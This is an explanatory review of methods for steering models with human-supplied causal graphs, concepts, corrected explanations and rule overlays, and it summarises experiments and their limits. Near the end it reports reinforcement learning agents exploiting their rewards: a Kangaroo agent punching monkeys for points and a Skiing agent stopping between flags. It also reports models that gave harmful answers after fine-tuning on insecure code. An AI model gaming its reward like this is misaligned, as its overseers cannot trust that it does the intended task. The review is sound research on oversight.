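In a simplified example, a causal chain runs from smoking to bronchitis with a weight of 0.6, and from bronchitis to breathlessness with a weight of 0.5. The example omits the step that turns the sums into probabilities. If the model predicts 0.2 for smoking, it computes 0.12 for bronchitis and 0.06 for breathlessness. A doctor who knows that the patient smokes changes the 0.2 to 1, and this single correction raises bronchitis to 0.6 and breathlessness to 0.3.

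De Felice and colleagues treat a concept correction as a special case of a causal intervention, so correcting a concept never changes the model's values for its causes. If a doctor enters "bronchitis: present", the model's value for smoking stays the same, even though learning that the patient has bronchitis makes it more likely that he smokes. Leaving that value unchanged would be right if the doctor had caused the bronchitis rather than found it, because intervening on an effect does not change its causes. The model also discards concepts that are not causes of whatever it has to predict. In the paper's lung-disease example, it drops abnormal X-rays when predicting breathlessness. It would also drop them if the task were to diagnose lung cancer, since the cancer causes the X-ray finding.

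The causal model was about as accurate as the alternatives. On chest X-rays, it detected collapsed lungs 80.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary network and 76.6% for a plain concept bottleneck. On a task derived from bird photographs, it reached 58.1%, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary network.

A program then simulated corrections, starting with concepts at the top of the graph and working down. The causal model's accuracy across the remaining concepts and the final label together rose more than the other models' did, and with fewer corrections. The advantage came largely from the intermediate concepts. When the program corrected one concept at a time, the final label improved by similar amounts in all the models. A doctor short of time would benefit from having fewer values left to check, but she should not expect a much better diagnosis.

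In another experiment, the models had to tell odd digits from even ones. Every odd digit was green in training, and every even digit was green in testing. Before any corrections, all the models relied on colour and failed, including the causal one, even though its graph had no arrow from colour to the answer. Once the program had entered the true digit, the causal model was right about 90% of the time, well ahead of the others. Knowing the digit should be enough to get every answer right, so something else was still affecting the output, probably the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$. The model sets these anew for each picture $x$, so colour can affect the answer through them without passing along any arrow.

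The fairness test used photographs of celebrities and an invented hiring manager who counted attractive people as qualified. In the causal graph, "attractive" led to "qualified", which led to "should be hired". De Felice and colleagues set "qualified" to a fixed value and measured how much "attractive" still affected the hiring decision. The effect was 0.0% in the causal model and between 12% and 22% in three models without a causal graph, where every concept leads straight to the decision. The causal model's result follows from its design, because "attractive" can affect the decision only through "qualified". This result covers only the value of the concept "attractive", and the applicant's looks could still influence the model's weights.

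### Missing, reversed and invented arrows

People will sometimes supply the wrong graph. What happens next depends on how the method uses it.

| Error | CREDO | Russo and Toni's method | Causal concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | If the expert states "no effect", training suppresses a real cause. If she says nothing, the network is free to use it. | The network cannot use a real cause directly. | A correction fails to reach a concept that it should change. |
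| Reversed arrow | The network treats a consequence as a cause, by the amount stated. | The network loses the real connection and may use the opposite one. | Correcting the effect changes the cause, and correcting the cause leaves the effect alone. |
| Invented arrow | The network has to respond to an irrelevant input. | The network may use an irrelevant input, as it could before. | A correction can change an unrelated concept. |

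De Felice and colleagues consider invented arrows the most dangerous errors in a causal graph. When they score a graph against the true one, they penalize an invented arrow by 1 point, a reversed one by a third of a point and a missing one by a quarter. These weights reflect their judgment about risk, not measured harm. A missing arrow could be just as bad for a doctor who relies on correcting the model's concepts, because she would assume that her correction had also changed the concepts further down the graph.

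Few experiments have tested wrong causal knowledge. Kancheti and colleagues used CREDO to make a network adopt false slopes for the effect of race when predicting how much medical care people would need. Accuracy was 86.3% with no constraint and 86.0% with a slope of zero. A slope of −2 lowered it to 85.0% and a slope of 3 to 83.4%. On artificial data where the true slope was 2, accuracy with slopes from 1 to 3 never fell much more than one point below the 87.6% reached with the right value. On heart-disease data, the network matched each of several slopes for cholesterol equally readily. CREDO thus enforces both true and false statements, and a developer who watches only the accuracy might not notice that a statement is false.

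Accuracy is even less informative for the causal bottleneck. De Felice and colleagues reversed, added or removed arrows in five graphs, altering between 5 and 100% of them. Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points between 5% and 100%. They also prove that the model can approximate any relationship between input and answer, whatever the graph, because its weights can adjust to compensate for wrong arrows.

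De Felice and colleagues present stable accuracy under altered graphs as robustness, which it is for someone who wants only the final answer. It is a problem for oversight, because if a model predicts equally well with a right graph and a wrong one, its accuracy is not evidence that the graph is right. A doctor may learn of the error only when a correction has the wrong effect. De Felice and colleagues did not repeat the correction and fairness tests with altered graphs, so how much a wrong graph would change those results is unknown. Russo and Toni tested their method's resistance to noise by adding irrelevant variables, but did not try wrong arrows.

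### How reliable are the people and programs that supply the arrows?

None of the three papers measured how often experts' causal statements are right. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert's claims are correct and leave checking them to future work. Russo and Toni acted as the experts themselves, and concede that some of their assumptions are disputable, for example that income does not affect capital gains.

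De Felice and colleagues build causal graphs with little expert input. A causal discovery algorithm first draws a graph from the data, leaving lines without arrows where it cannot determine the direction. A language model with access to relevant documents then either gives each of these lines a direction or deletes it. The program runs each question ten times and uses the most common answer. The researchers compared the results with five published graphs and counted the wrong connections.

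| Graph | True arrows | Random guessing | Language model alone | Data alone | Data, then language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | 8 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Proteins in cells | 17 | 18 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Car insurance | 52 | 117 | 351 | 19 | 18 |
| Patient monitoring | 46 | 222 | 543 | 13 | 10 |
| Hail forecasting | 66 | 513 | 107 | 22 | 22 |

On four of the five graphs, the language model working alone did worse than random guessing. On car insurance it was wrong about every possible pair of variables, a result so extreme that it may be due more to how the program asked the questions than to gaps in the model's knowledge. The model was much more useful when it only chose directions for connections that the algorithm had left undirected. For the proteins, the algorithm had found all 17 connections from the data but none of their directions, and the language model got ten of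 the directions right. On the hail forecasts it made no difference. In this role, the model could not remove a wrong arrow or add a missing one.

Newer models helped in some fields and not in others. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 left three errors in the protein graph, compared with about eight for the older GPT-4o. On car insurance, GPT-5 left 19.5 errors on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o, and on hail forecasting the two did equally well. Models newer than GPT-5, the latest one tested, may do better. But all five graphs are well-known benchmarks that could have been in the training data, so language models may do worse on a clinic's own variables.

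Replacing the expert with a language model also changes the role of a causal graph in oversight. The doctor now has to judge a graph drawn by the language model instead of contributing her own knowledge. That may be easier than drawing one from scratch, but it leaves her open to automation bias.

### No tests with users

The argument for oversight needs evidence that people can supply a causal graph and get the changes they intended. The three papers do not test this, and no other published experiment seems to have had people supply a graph to a learning system and then measured their trust in it or their control over it. Russo and Toni say they believe their method improves trustworthiness, and they plan to study whether experts can understand and contest the model's output. Research on how people use causal diagrams to make their own decisions is relevant, but it does not involve changing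 a model.

An experiment would have to measure controllability as well as perceived control. A user who deleted the 16 absurd arrows from the census graph would see the graph become more sensible with each deletion. She might well feel in control of the network, even though it would predict income no better than before.

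## Rules and corrected explanations

An expert who draws a causal graph describes the world independently of what any model has learned. She can also examine which features a model relied on for a particular decision and say which ones it should have ignored. This *explanation correction* can be useful even when the decision was right.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma did well in the records because they had received better care from the start. The model fitted those records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would have given asthma patients low priority.

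### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues let a person mark inputs as irrelevant and then penalise the model for responding to them. Yan and colleagues later used the same kind of penalty on concept scores. Here, the table of 1s and 0s, $A$, marks each input $d$ that should not matter in example $n$:

$$
\text{loss} = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight penalty}}
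$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the right answer for example $n$, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives it, and the $\theta_i$ are the model's weights.

Take an invented classifier with two inputs, a ragged border and a ruler, each either 0 or 1. In training, every melanoma has both and every harmless mole has neither. Two models fit these photographs equally well:

$$
\text{A:}\quad z = 2\,(\text{border}) + 2\,(\text{ruler}) - 2 \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad z = 4\,(\text{border}) - 2
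$$

Both give a melanoma a probability $p$ of 0.88 and a harmless mole 0.12, so their prediction error is the same, about 0.13 per photograph. The ordinary weight penalty favours A, because $2^2 + 2^2$ is less than $4^2$. Now the doctor marks the ruler as irrelevant. With two possible answers, the slope inside the "right reasons" term works out as the ruler's weight times $(1 - 2p)$. For a melanoma, this gives

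$$
\text{A:}\quad \big[2\,(1 - 2 \times 0.88)\big]^2 \approx 2.3 \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad 0
$$

If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.23 to A's loss for each photograph and nothing to B's, so training now favours B. For a photograph of a harmless mole beside a ruler, A predicts a 0.5 probability of melanoma, while B still predicts 0.12.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the slopes of irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant input should have a small slope when the model's prediction is far from changing. They preferred a penalty to an outright ban because people's markings may be imprecise. $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because the usual method is to pick the value that predicts best on held-out data, and the held-out photographs probably contain rulers too. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms about equal. If $\lambda_1$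 is much too large, the model does no better than guessing.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. An uncorrected network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for the same network trained and tested on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised the accuracy to that of the network trained without them. But Ross and colleagues had added the squares themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels to mark. They acknowledge that marking inputs this way may be hard when individual inputs mean nothing to people.

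When nobody knows which inputs to mark as irrelevant, they suggest training one model, marking the inputs it relied on most, and training another. After several rounds, an expert can choose between models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. On the digits, the second model no longer depended on the squares, though some later ones did again.

### Correcting one explanation at a time

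With this penalty, somebody has to mark irrelevant inputs before training. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, spread the work over a series of exchanges that they call *explanatory interactive learning*. For the skin classifier, one round would go like this:

1. **Query.** The program picks an unlabelled photograph, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. **Explanation.** The model gives its diagnosis. A separate tool called LIME hides different parts of the picture, records how the output changes, and highlights the parts that mattered most.
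3. **Correction.** If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor supplies the right one. If it is right but the tool has highlighted the ruler, she marks the ruler as irrelevant. If both are right, she does nothing.
4. **Counterexamples.** The program copies the photograph, keeps the label and replaces the ruler, for instance with random pixels.
5. **Retraining.** The model learns from the enlarged dataset, and the next round begins.

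Within each set of copies, the ruler's part of the picture varies while the diagnosis stays the same, so the ruler predicts the diagnosis less well. The method works with any type of model because it changes the data and not the loss.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading square. A program supplied the corrections, which were always right and complete. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for each training picture, which doubled the dataset, raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% achieved with Ross and colleagues' penalty. In another test, two rules fitted the labels equally well and the corrections supported one of them. A classifier that concentrates its weight on a few inputs moved towards the supported rule, but one that spreads its weight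 over many inputs hardly changed. The effect of a correction therefore also depends on whether the model can readily represent the rule the person intends.

They also ran a small study of trust. Seventeen undergraduates watched three sessions in which a system learned to classify tiny black-and-white images. Only the explanations differed between sessions. The images, predictions and labels were the same each time, with three wrong predictions followed by two right ones.

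| Students who said yes, out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations that became right | Explanations that stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned to classify the images correctly | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| It learned the right rule | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| I would like to check it on ten more images | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The explanations clearly affected what the students believed, and in a sensible direction if the explanations were true, which the students could not check. The students only watched, so the study cannot show whether correcting a model makes people trust it more. It does suggest that people will trust a model whose explanations look right, which would be a mistake if training had improved the explanations but barely changed the model's behaviour.

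### Does the model stop using the feature?

This can happen with a penalty on slopes, because a slope describes only very small changes. Suppose that $r$ is 0 without a ruler and 1 with one, and that part of a network computes

$$
h(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(r - 0.5)}}
$$

The network's output rises from almost 0 at $r = 0$ to almost 1 at $r = 1$, so adding a ruler could reverse the diagnosis. Yet the slope at both ends is only about 0.0009. Real photographs either have a ruler ($r = 1$) or don't ($r = 0$), so a penalty based on the slopes at those two points would barely penalize the network for using the ruler.

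Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested how much this kind of training changes behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothes on to photographic backgrounds and added a clue to the right answer: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the models on pictures where the clue was random. Two of their methods constrained the explanation, either by penalising any importance it gave to areas outside the garment or by aligning it with the garment's outline. Another method trained the model on additional pictures that showed only the garment, without constraining the explanation.

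Constraining the explanations increased the share of highlighted importance that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the clue by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It was also the most effective way to get models to recognise garments shown without the clue and to stop them guessing from the clue alone, at least for squares and strongly matching backgrounds. No method worked reliably against the tint, which also covers the garment.

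Even these modest gains are probably overstated. For each method, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength that scored best on the test pictures without the clue, but a clinic whose photographs all contain the usual rulers would have no such pictures to use. They relate the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The opposite mismatch also occurred. With strongly matching backgrounds, training on the garment alone improved the model's behaviour, but all six explanation tools they tried then became worse at identifying what the model was sensitive to.

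The same idea may have worked so well on the digits because Ross and colleagues used a small network and plain backgrounds. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that penalties become less effective in more complex models. In its artificial data, penalties reduced reliance on a misleading feature that was correlated only with known concepts. They mostly failed when the feature was also correlated with unknown concepts, or very strongly with the answer, unless the penalty used accurate estimates of each feature's causal effect. The ruler could easily be one of these hard cases, because doctors use it when they see something worrying, which may not be among the known concepts.

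Other researchers are trying to improve the explanations used in training. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) argues that the usual explanations are too unreliable to optimise, and reports 20% fewer errors than earlier methods when training also makes the explanations more stable. With any of these methods, an explanation that highlights the mole is weak evidence that the model now ignores rulers. Pasting rulers into photographs, as Winkler and colleagues did, tests this directly.

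### Editing a rule without retraining

A model can fit its data and still be out of date because the world has changed. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes an *overlay*, a layer of rules between the model and its users. An algorithm summarises the model's behaviour as short if-then rules. When a user disagrees with a rule and edits it, the overlay applies the edit to the next case without changing the model.

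Suppose a lender's model comes with the rule "approve if income is above $40,000 and the applicant has been in the job for more than 24 months". The lender decides that more than 12 months is now enough. Retraining on past decisions would not help because they all follow the old policy. Instead, a manager changes 24 to 12 in the rule.

The model rejects an applicant who has been in her job for 18 months. She meets the new rule but not the old one, so the overlay changes her 18 months to 25, just past the old limit, and runs the model again. If the model now approves her, her time in the job was the reason for the rejection, and she gets the loan. If it still rejects her, the soft version of the overlay accepts that result, while the hard version follows the new rule.

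| Applicant | Model alone | Model after the change | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, 18 months, few debts | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| $50,000, 18 months, heavy debts | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| $50,000, 36 months, heavy debts | Reject | Reject (nothing to change) | Reject | Approve |
| $20,000, 18 months, few debts | Reject | Not run | Reject | Reject |

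The third applicant shows a risk of the hard version. The policy change has nothing to do with him, but he meets the edited rule, which leaves out debts because it is only a summary of the model. By editing one number, the manager turned that summary into a binding policy. The soft version avoids this, but it works only if the rule is close to the model's boundary. If that boundary is actually at 30 months, changing 18 to 25 achieves nothing.

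Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four standard datasets, with a program in place of the user. The program's edits came from rules learned on the complete dataset, which would include the test cases, so it had more information than any real user could. The soft version improved on the model between retrainings and usually did better than the hard version. The exception was a tic-tac-toe task, where exact rules determine the answer. When the original model had seen only 2% of the data, the soft version soon fell behind a model that kept retraining on new labels, but the hard version overtook both. Because no people edited rules in these tests, they don't show whether a loan officer or clinician would foresee what happens to the third applicant.

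A person can change what a model bases its predictions on with a soft penalty, a hard constraint during training (Russo and Toni, for example, fix some connections at zero) or an overlay.

| | Soft penalty | Hard constraint in training | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the model obey? | No. It can go on using the ruler if that reduces its errors by more than the penalty costs. | Yes, but only for the input or connection named. | The model does not change. The hard version imposes the rule on its decisions, and the soft version does not. |
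| What if the data disagree? | Training settles on a compromise, which depends on the size of the penalty. | The constraint prevails. The model may find a substitute, such as ink marks in place of rulers. | In the soft version, the model's answer to the altered case prevails. In the hard version, the rule does. |
| Can people undo it? | Only by retraining. | Only by retraining. | Yes, at once, by deleting the rule. |

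The last row matters a great deal to a supervisor who may be wrong. With an overlay, she can withdraw a mistake the same day, whereas a false causal prior stays in the weights until someone retrains the model. But an overlay leaves the faulty model in place, and the edits can accumulate and contradict one another. Daly and colleagues kept their rules free of conflicts and suggest moving an edit into training once the data reflect it.

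### Counting the same evidence twice

All these methods treat a person's feedback as information the data did not already contain, which is doubtful if she has just looked at the model's explanation. A doctor may agree that a dark patch matters partly because the explanation highlighted it, and the method then counts her agreement as independent confirmation.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, propose a correction. Suppose the model tells a user that a word has a probability of 0.8 of being relevant, and she answers 0.9. In odds, she has gone from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1. If she combined her own knowledge with the model's figure rationally, her knowledge accounts only for the difference:

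$$
\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.8/0.2} = \frac{9}{4} = 2.25
$$

A program that treated her 0.9 as independent evidence would multiply the odds of 4 to 1 by 9 and get 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97, which is more certain than she is. Multiplying by 2.25 instead gives 9 to 1, which matches her 0.9. If she had agreed with 0.8, the factor would be 1, because she would have added no new information.

In the experiment, students and researchers used sliders to judge how relevant 70 words and phrases were for predicting the star ratings of kitchen products. The model learned from only 500 reviews. The sliders started at the model's own estimates for 22 people and at zero for another 23. Feedback lowered the average squared error from 1.835 to 1.744 in the first group and 1.749 in the second. Removing the part of the first group's answers that came from the model's estimates lowered the error further, to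 1.705, and improved the result for all 22 people, including the ten who said they had paid the estimates little attention.

People had something to add to the model's estimates. The model gave "recommend" a probability of only 0.16, and both groups put it above 0.7. But people who saw the model's estimates also moved their answers towards them. For "great", which the model rated at 1.00, the average answer was 0.95 among those who saw the estimate and 0.83 among those who did not. Daee and colleagues accept that real users are not fully rational, so the correction is only approximate.

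### Local fixes and overall performance

People can also give poor feedback when they watch a score while they edit. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with machine learning experience to improve a model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Each participant decided whether the model should keep or drop each of 56 words. For each word, the screen showed examples of its use and the model's score on 100 reviews with and without the word. The model retrained after every deletion.

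By the end, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had risen from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews. On 2,500 reviews that nobody had used for feedback, it had fallen from 0.774 to 0.763. That drop could be chance, so the experiment shows no benefit but doesn't establish harm. Still, a participant who trusted the score on her screen would have believed she had improved the model by four points. In a set of 100, a handful of reviews that happen to contain a word can make that word look useful or harmful.

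In a statistical model of the participants' choices, a word's emotional strength counted about three times as much as the change in score. To see whether another balance would work better, Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different strategies, datasets and learning algorithms. None of the strategies improved the models on average. Edits helped slightly with only 500 texts and hurt slightly with 5,000, presumably because a model with more data has less to learn from a person's sense of which words matter.

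Daee and colleagues' volunteers did better with a similar task because they gave their opinions in a single round, with no score to improve, and the model treated their answers as evidence to weigh against the reviews. Wu and colleagues' participants deleted words outright, one after another. Stumpf and colleagues had seen the same contrast between strict and looser uses of advice in their email sorter.

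Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to choosing words for text classifiers. They suggest giving people an overall picture of the model before inviting changes, and asking them to check data quality or analyse errors instead of adjusting single features. *Orbit* (2024), a tool for designing ranking systems, follows the first suggestion by showing results for single examples alongside results for the whole dataset. A clinic that lets its doctors edit a classifier also needs a set of photographs that the doctors never see while editing. Daee and colleagues point out that held-back data become part of the training set once people adjust a model in response to its score on them.

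## Supplied concepts in language models and reinforcement learning agents

Systems that act or write are harder to steer than a skin classifier, which performs the same task on every photograph and whose output does not affect the next photograph. A self-driving car makes many decisions a second, and each one changes what its cameras record next. People can ask a chatbot about anything, so no expert can list in advance every concept it will need.

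### Copying an expert for the wrong reasons

*Imitation learning* trains a *policy*, a system that chooses an action for each situation, on records of what an expert saw and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong with two cars that learn from the same driver. The first car's input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, braking when the light is on is nearly always right, so the policy learns to do that. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second car, whose input leaves out the dashboard, learns to brake for the pedestrian.

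The extra information makes the driving worse, but a test on held-out recordings would not reveal the fault, because the light is just as reliable there. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, though the numbers varied widely.

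Anyone who knows about the brake light can mask it. De Haan and colleagues wanted a method for cases where nobody knows which inputs caused the expert's actions. With $n$ inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. They train one network to work with all of them:

$$
\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)
$$

$X$ lists the inputs, and the mask $G$ has a 1 for each input the policy may use and a 0 for the rest. Training draws masks at random. With three inputs (a pedestrian ahead, the distance to the next car and the brake light) there are eight masks, and the right one is (1, 1, 0).

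To find the right mask, the program collects situations where different masks lead to different actions and asks the expert what to do. When a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off, the policy with mask (0, 0, 1) drives on, while the one with (1, 1, 0) brakes. The expert brakes, so the first mask gets a lower score. A regression on many such scores estimates how much each input helps, so the program does not have to try every mask.

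The researchers tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of two simple control tasks and three Atari games. On the control tasks, the queries identified the true causes, and the policy earned more reward than one trained with DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to do as well on one task and tens of thousands on the other. But the queries closed only part of the gap to a policy that had never received the misleading input, and they did not work on the Atari games. Running the policies and comparing their total rewards worked better, which suggests that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for doing the task well. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also learns from an expert's recorded actions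 but finds misleading inputs by varying the task's starting state, without further questions to the expert.

The method also needs each input to represent one thing, much as a concept does. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task, the average reward after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. Their experts were all trained programs, so the advice was again simulated.

### A Pong player that followed the wrong paddle

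*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their positions. It then calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects, using functions that people have chosen. A small neural network learns to use these relations to choose actions, and a program then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

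In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When the researchers read the tree of their Pong agent, they found that it based its moves on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the height of the opponent's paddle is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's (0.996). When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both their agent and ordinary neural networks did no better than random play. Heat maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone relying on them would have thought the networks played sensibly.

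The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent could play both versions of the game. In other games they added rewards based on the named concepts:

| Game | Ordinary network | SCoBot | SCoBot with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |

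In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb to her captured child, but punching monkeys earns more points. An extra reward for moving towards the child led the agent to complete the level. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the flags that skiers must pass between. It learned to stop between them, which the researchers had not predicted even though they understood every concept in the reward. The agent skied down the slope only after they also rewarded speed.

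This is strong evidence that readable concepts can expose a fault nobody had noticed, but weaker evidence about people in general, because the researchers chose what to remove and simulated the expert's feedback. They also took the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of the picture. When they added detection errors, agents with neural networks still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. Some games need concepts the agent did not have, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man.

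### Making the named concept drive the action

A flight controller is too complicated for a short decision tree, so its developers may attach concepts to a neural network instead. The displayed concept could then be "climb" even though something else determines the action. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma et al., 2026) introduces CCW-Net, which is meant to prevent this by training the concepts to pass three causal tests. CCW-Net leaves an existing network unchanged, converts that network's internal numbers into one list per concept, and calculates a new action from the lists alone.

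Write $h(M)$ for the action that the concept lists $M$ produce, $h(0)$ for the action when every concept is off, and $h(j)$ for the action when only concept $j$ is on. For an expert's action $Y$, the tests are:

$$
\text{Necessity:}\quad h(M \text{ with an absent concept switched on}) = h(M)
$$

$$
\text{Sufficiency:}\quad h(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \big[h(j) - h(0)\big] = Y
$$

$$
\text{Independence:}\quad h(M) - h(0) = \sum_{j} \big[h(j) - h(0)\big]
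$$

Suppose an aircraft is chasing another, and the present concepts are "lead pursuit" (aiming ahead of the target) and "climb". With all concepts off, the command to the controls is 0. Lead pursuit alone makes it 1, climb alone makes it 4, and the expert's command is 5. Sufficiency holds because 1 and 4 add up to 5. Independence fails if both concepts together produce 7 instead of 5. Necessity requires that switching on "dive", an absent concept, leave the command unchanged. Training penalises the square of each departure from these equations. A further penalty discourages the network from relying on only one of the present concepts.

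Rountree and colleagues swapped concept values between similar moments of flight and recorded how much the command changed. Concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect in CCW-Net, 88.1% in the same network without the causal training, and 50.0% in an earlier design called CW-Net. Although CW-Net identified the concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy on the two groups of manoeuvres, their values did not show what was driving its actions. In a car-racing game, the corresponding shares were 89.8%, 87.5% and 33.1%. Most of the improvement over CW-Net therefore came from the new architecture, in which an absent concept contributes almost nothing.

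Wrong concept labels did a lot of damage that would not show up in ordinary checks. In a separate series of flight tests, mislabelling 10% of the training data reduced the present concepts' share from 97.3% to 71.6% but hardly changed concept accuracy.

The necessity test is questionable. Not having red feathers is good evidence that a bird is not a cardinal, yet Rountree and colleagues count any effect of an absent concept against a model. On bird photographs, absent concepts accounted for 58.4% of the effect in an ordinary concept bottleneck, and some of that may have been sound reasoning. The test could also interfere with corrections. If the network wrongly outputs "climb" and a pilot switches on "dive" without switching off "climb", she is making the kind of change the network was trained to ignore.

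### Language models with named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) begins with models that classify texts, for instance as positive or negative restaurant reviews. ChatGPT proposed the concepts, 208 to 476 per dataset. Another model scored how closely each text matched each concept in meaning, which avoided querying a language model millions of times.

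These scores were often wrong, so the researchers corrected them automatically with the true labels. ChatGPT had proposed "overpriced" as a sign of a negative review, so the program set "overpriced" to zero in every positive review. This raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, but it also built leakage into the training data and changed what the concept means. When a reviewer calls a restaurant overpriced but wonderful, the model learns to output zero for "overpriced".

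Crowdworkers rated how well each concept's name fitted its highest-scoring texts, giving the models an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an earlier method. The highest-scoring texts for "overpriced" will probably be complaints about price either way, so this check would not reveal the problem. In another test, when the researchers removed "overpriced" from the model, its classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found the concept in 79% of these reviews. The other 564 may have changed for reasons that a user trying to remove complaints about price would not expect.

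Writing text requires far more concepts than classifying it, so Sun and colleagues added unnamed values beside the named concepts. In these tests, the named concepts were only the datasets' labels, such as "sport" and "business". The unnamed values could have made the named ones irrelevant. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the unnamed values during training until a second classifier could detect the concepts from them no better than chance. They then set one concept to a high value and the others to zero. Between 76 and 95% of the resulting texts matched the chosen concept, compared with 21 to 69% without the extra training.

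Newer models have many more concepts, but people rarely choose them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many methods rely on concepts proposed by language models. In the largest example here, Steerling-8B, an automated pipeline labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Its developer, Guide Labs, explains in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that the model represents each step of its writing as a sum of three parts: labelled concepts, concepts it found during training, and a remainder. The final calculation is linear, so a user can see how much each concept added to the choice of a word and can turn any concept up or down without retraining. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes suppressing concepts to steer the model away from giving instructions for explosives.

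A forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release argues that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each word comes from the concept module. This answers part of the objection, because the module clearly affects the output, but it does not show whether each concept's value represents only the named concept. Some concepts also start without a human label. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands that the model was never trained to learn, including ones for British spelling and broken text encoding.

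### Concepts in fine-tuning and reward models

People can also use concepts to control what a finished language model learns from further training, or *fine-tuning*. This can have surprising side effects. Models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code, for example, have gone on to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, look for directions in the model's internal numbers that correspond to unwanted concepts. If $v$ is such a direction, with length 1, they remove it from the model's internal numbers $h$ during fine-tuning:

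$$
h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v
$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, so the training cannot use the first number. The researchers inspected candidate directions and chose which to remove. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the method reduced harmful answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained for.

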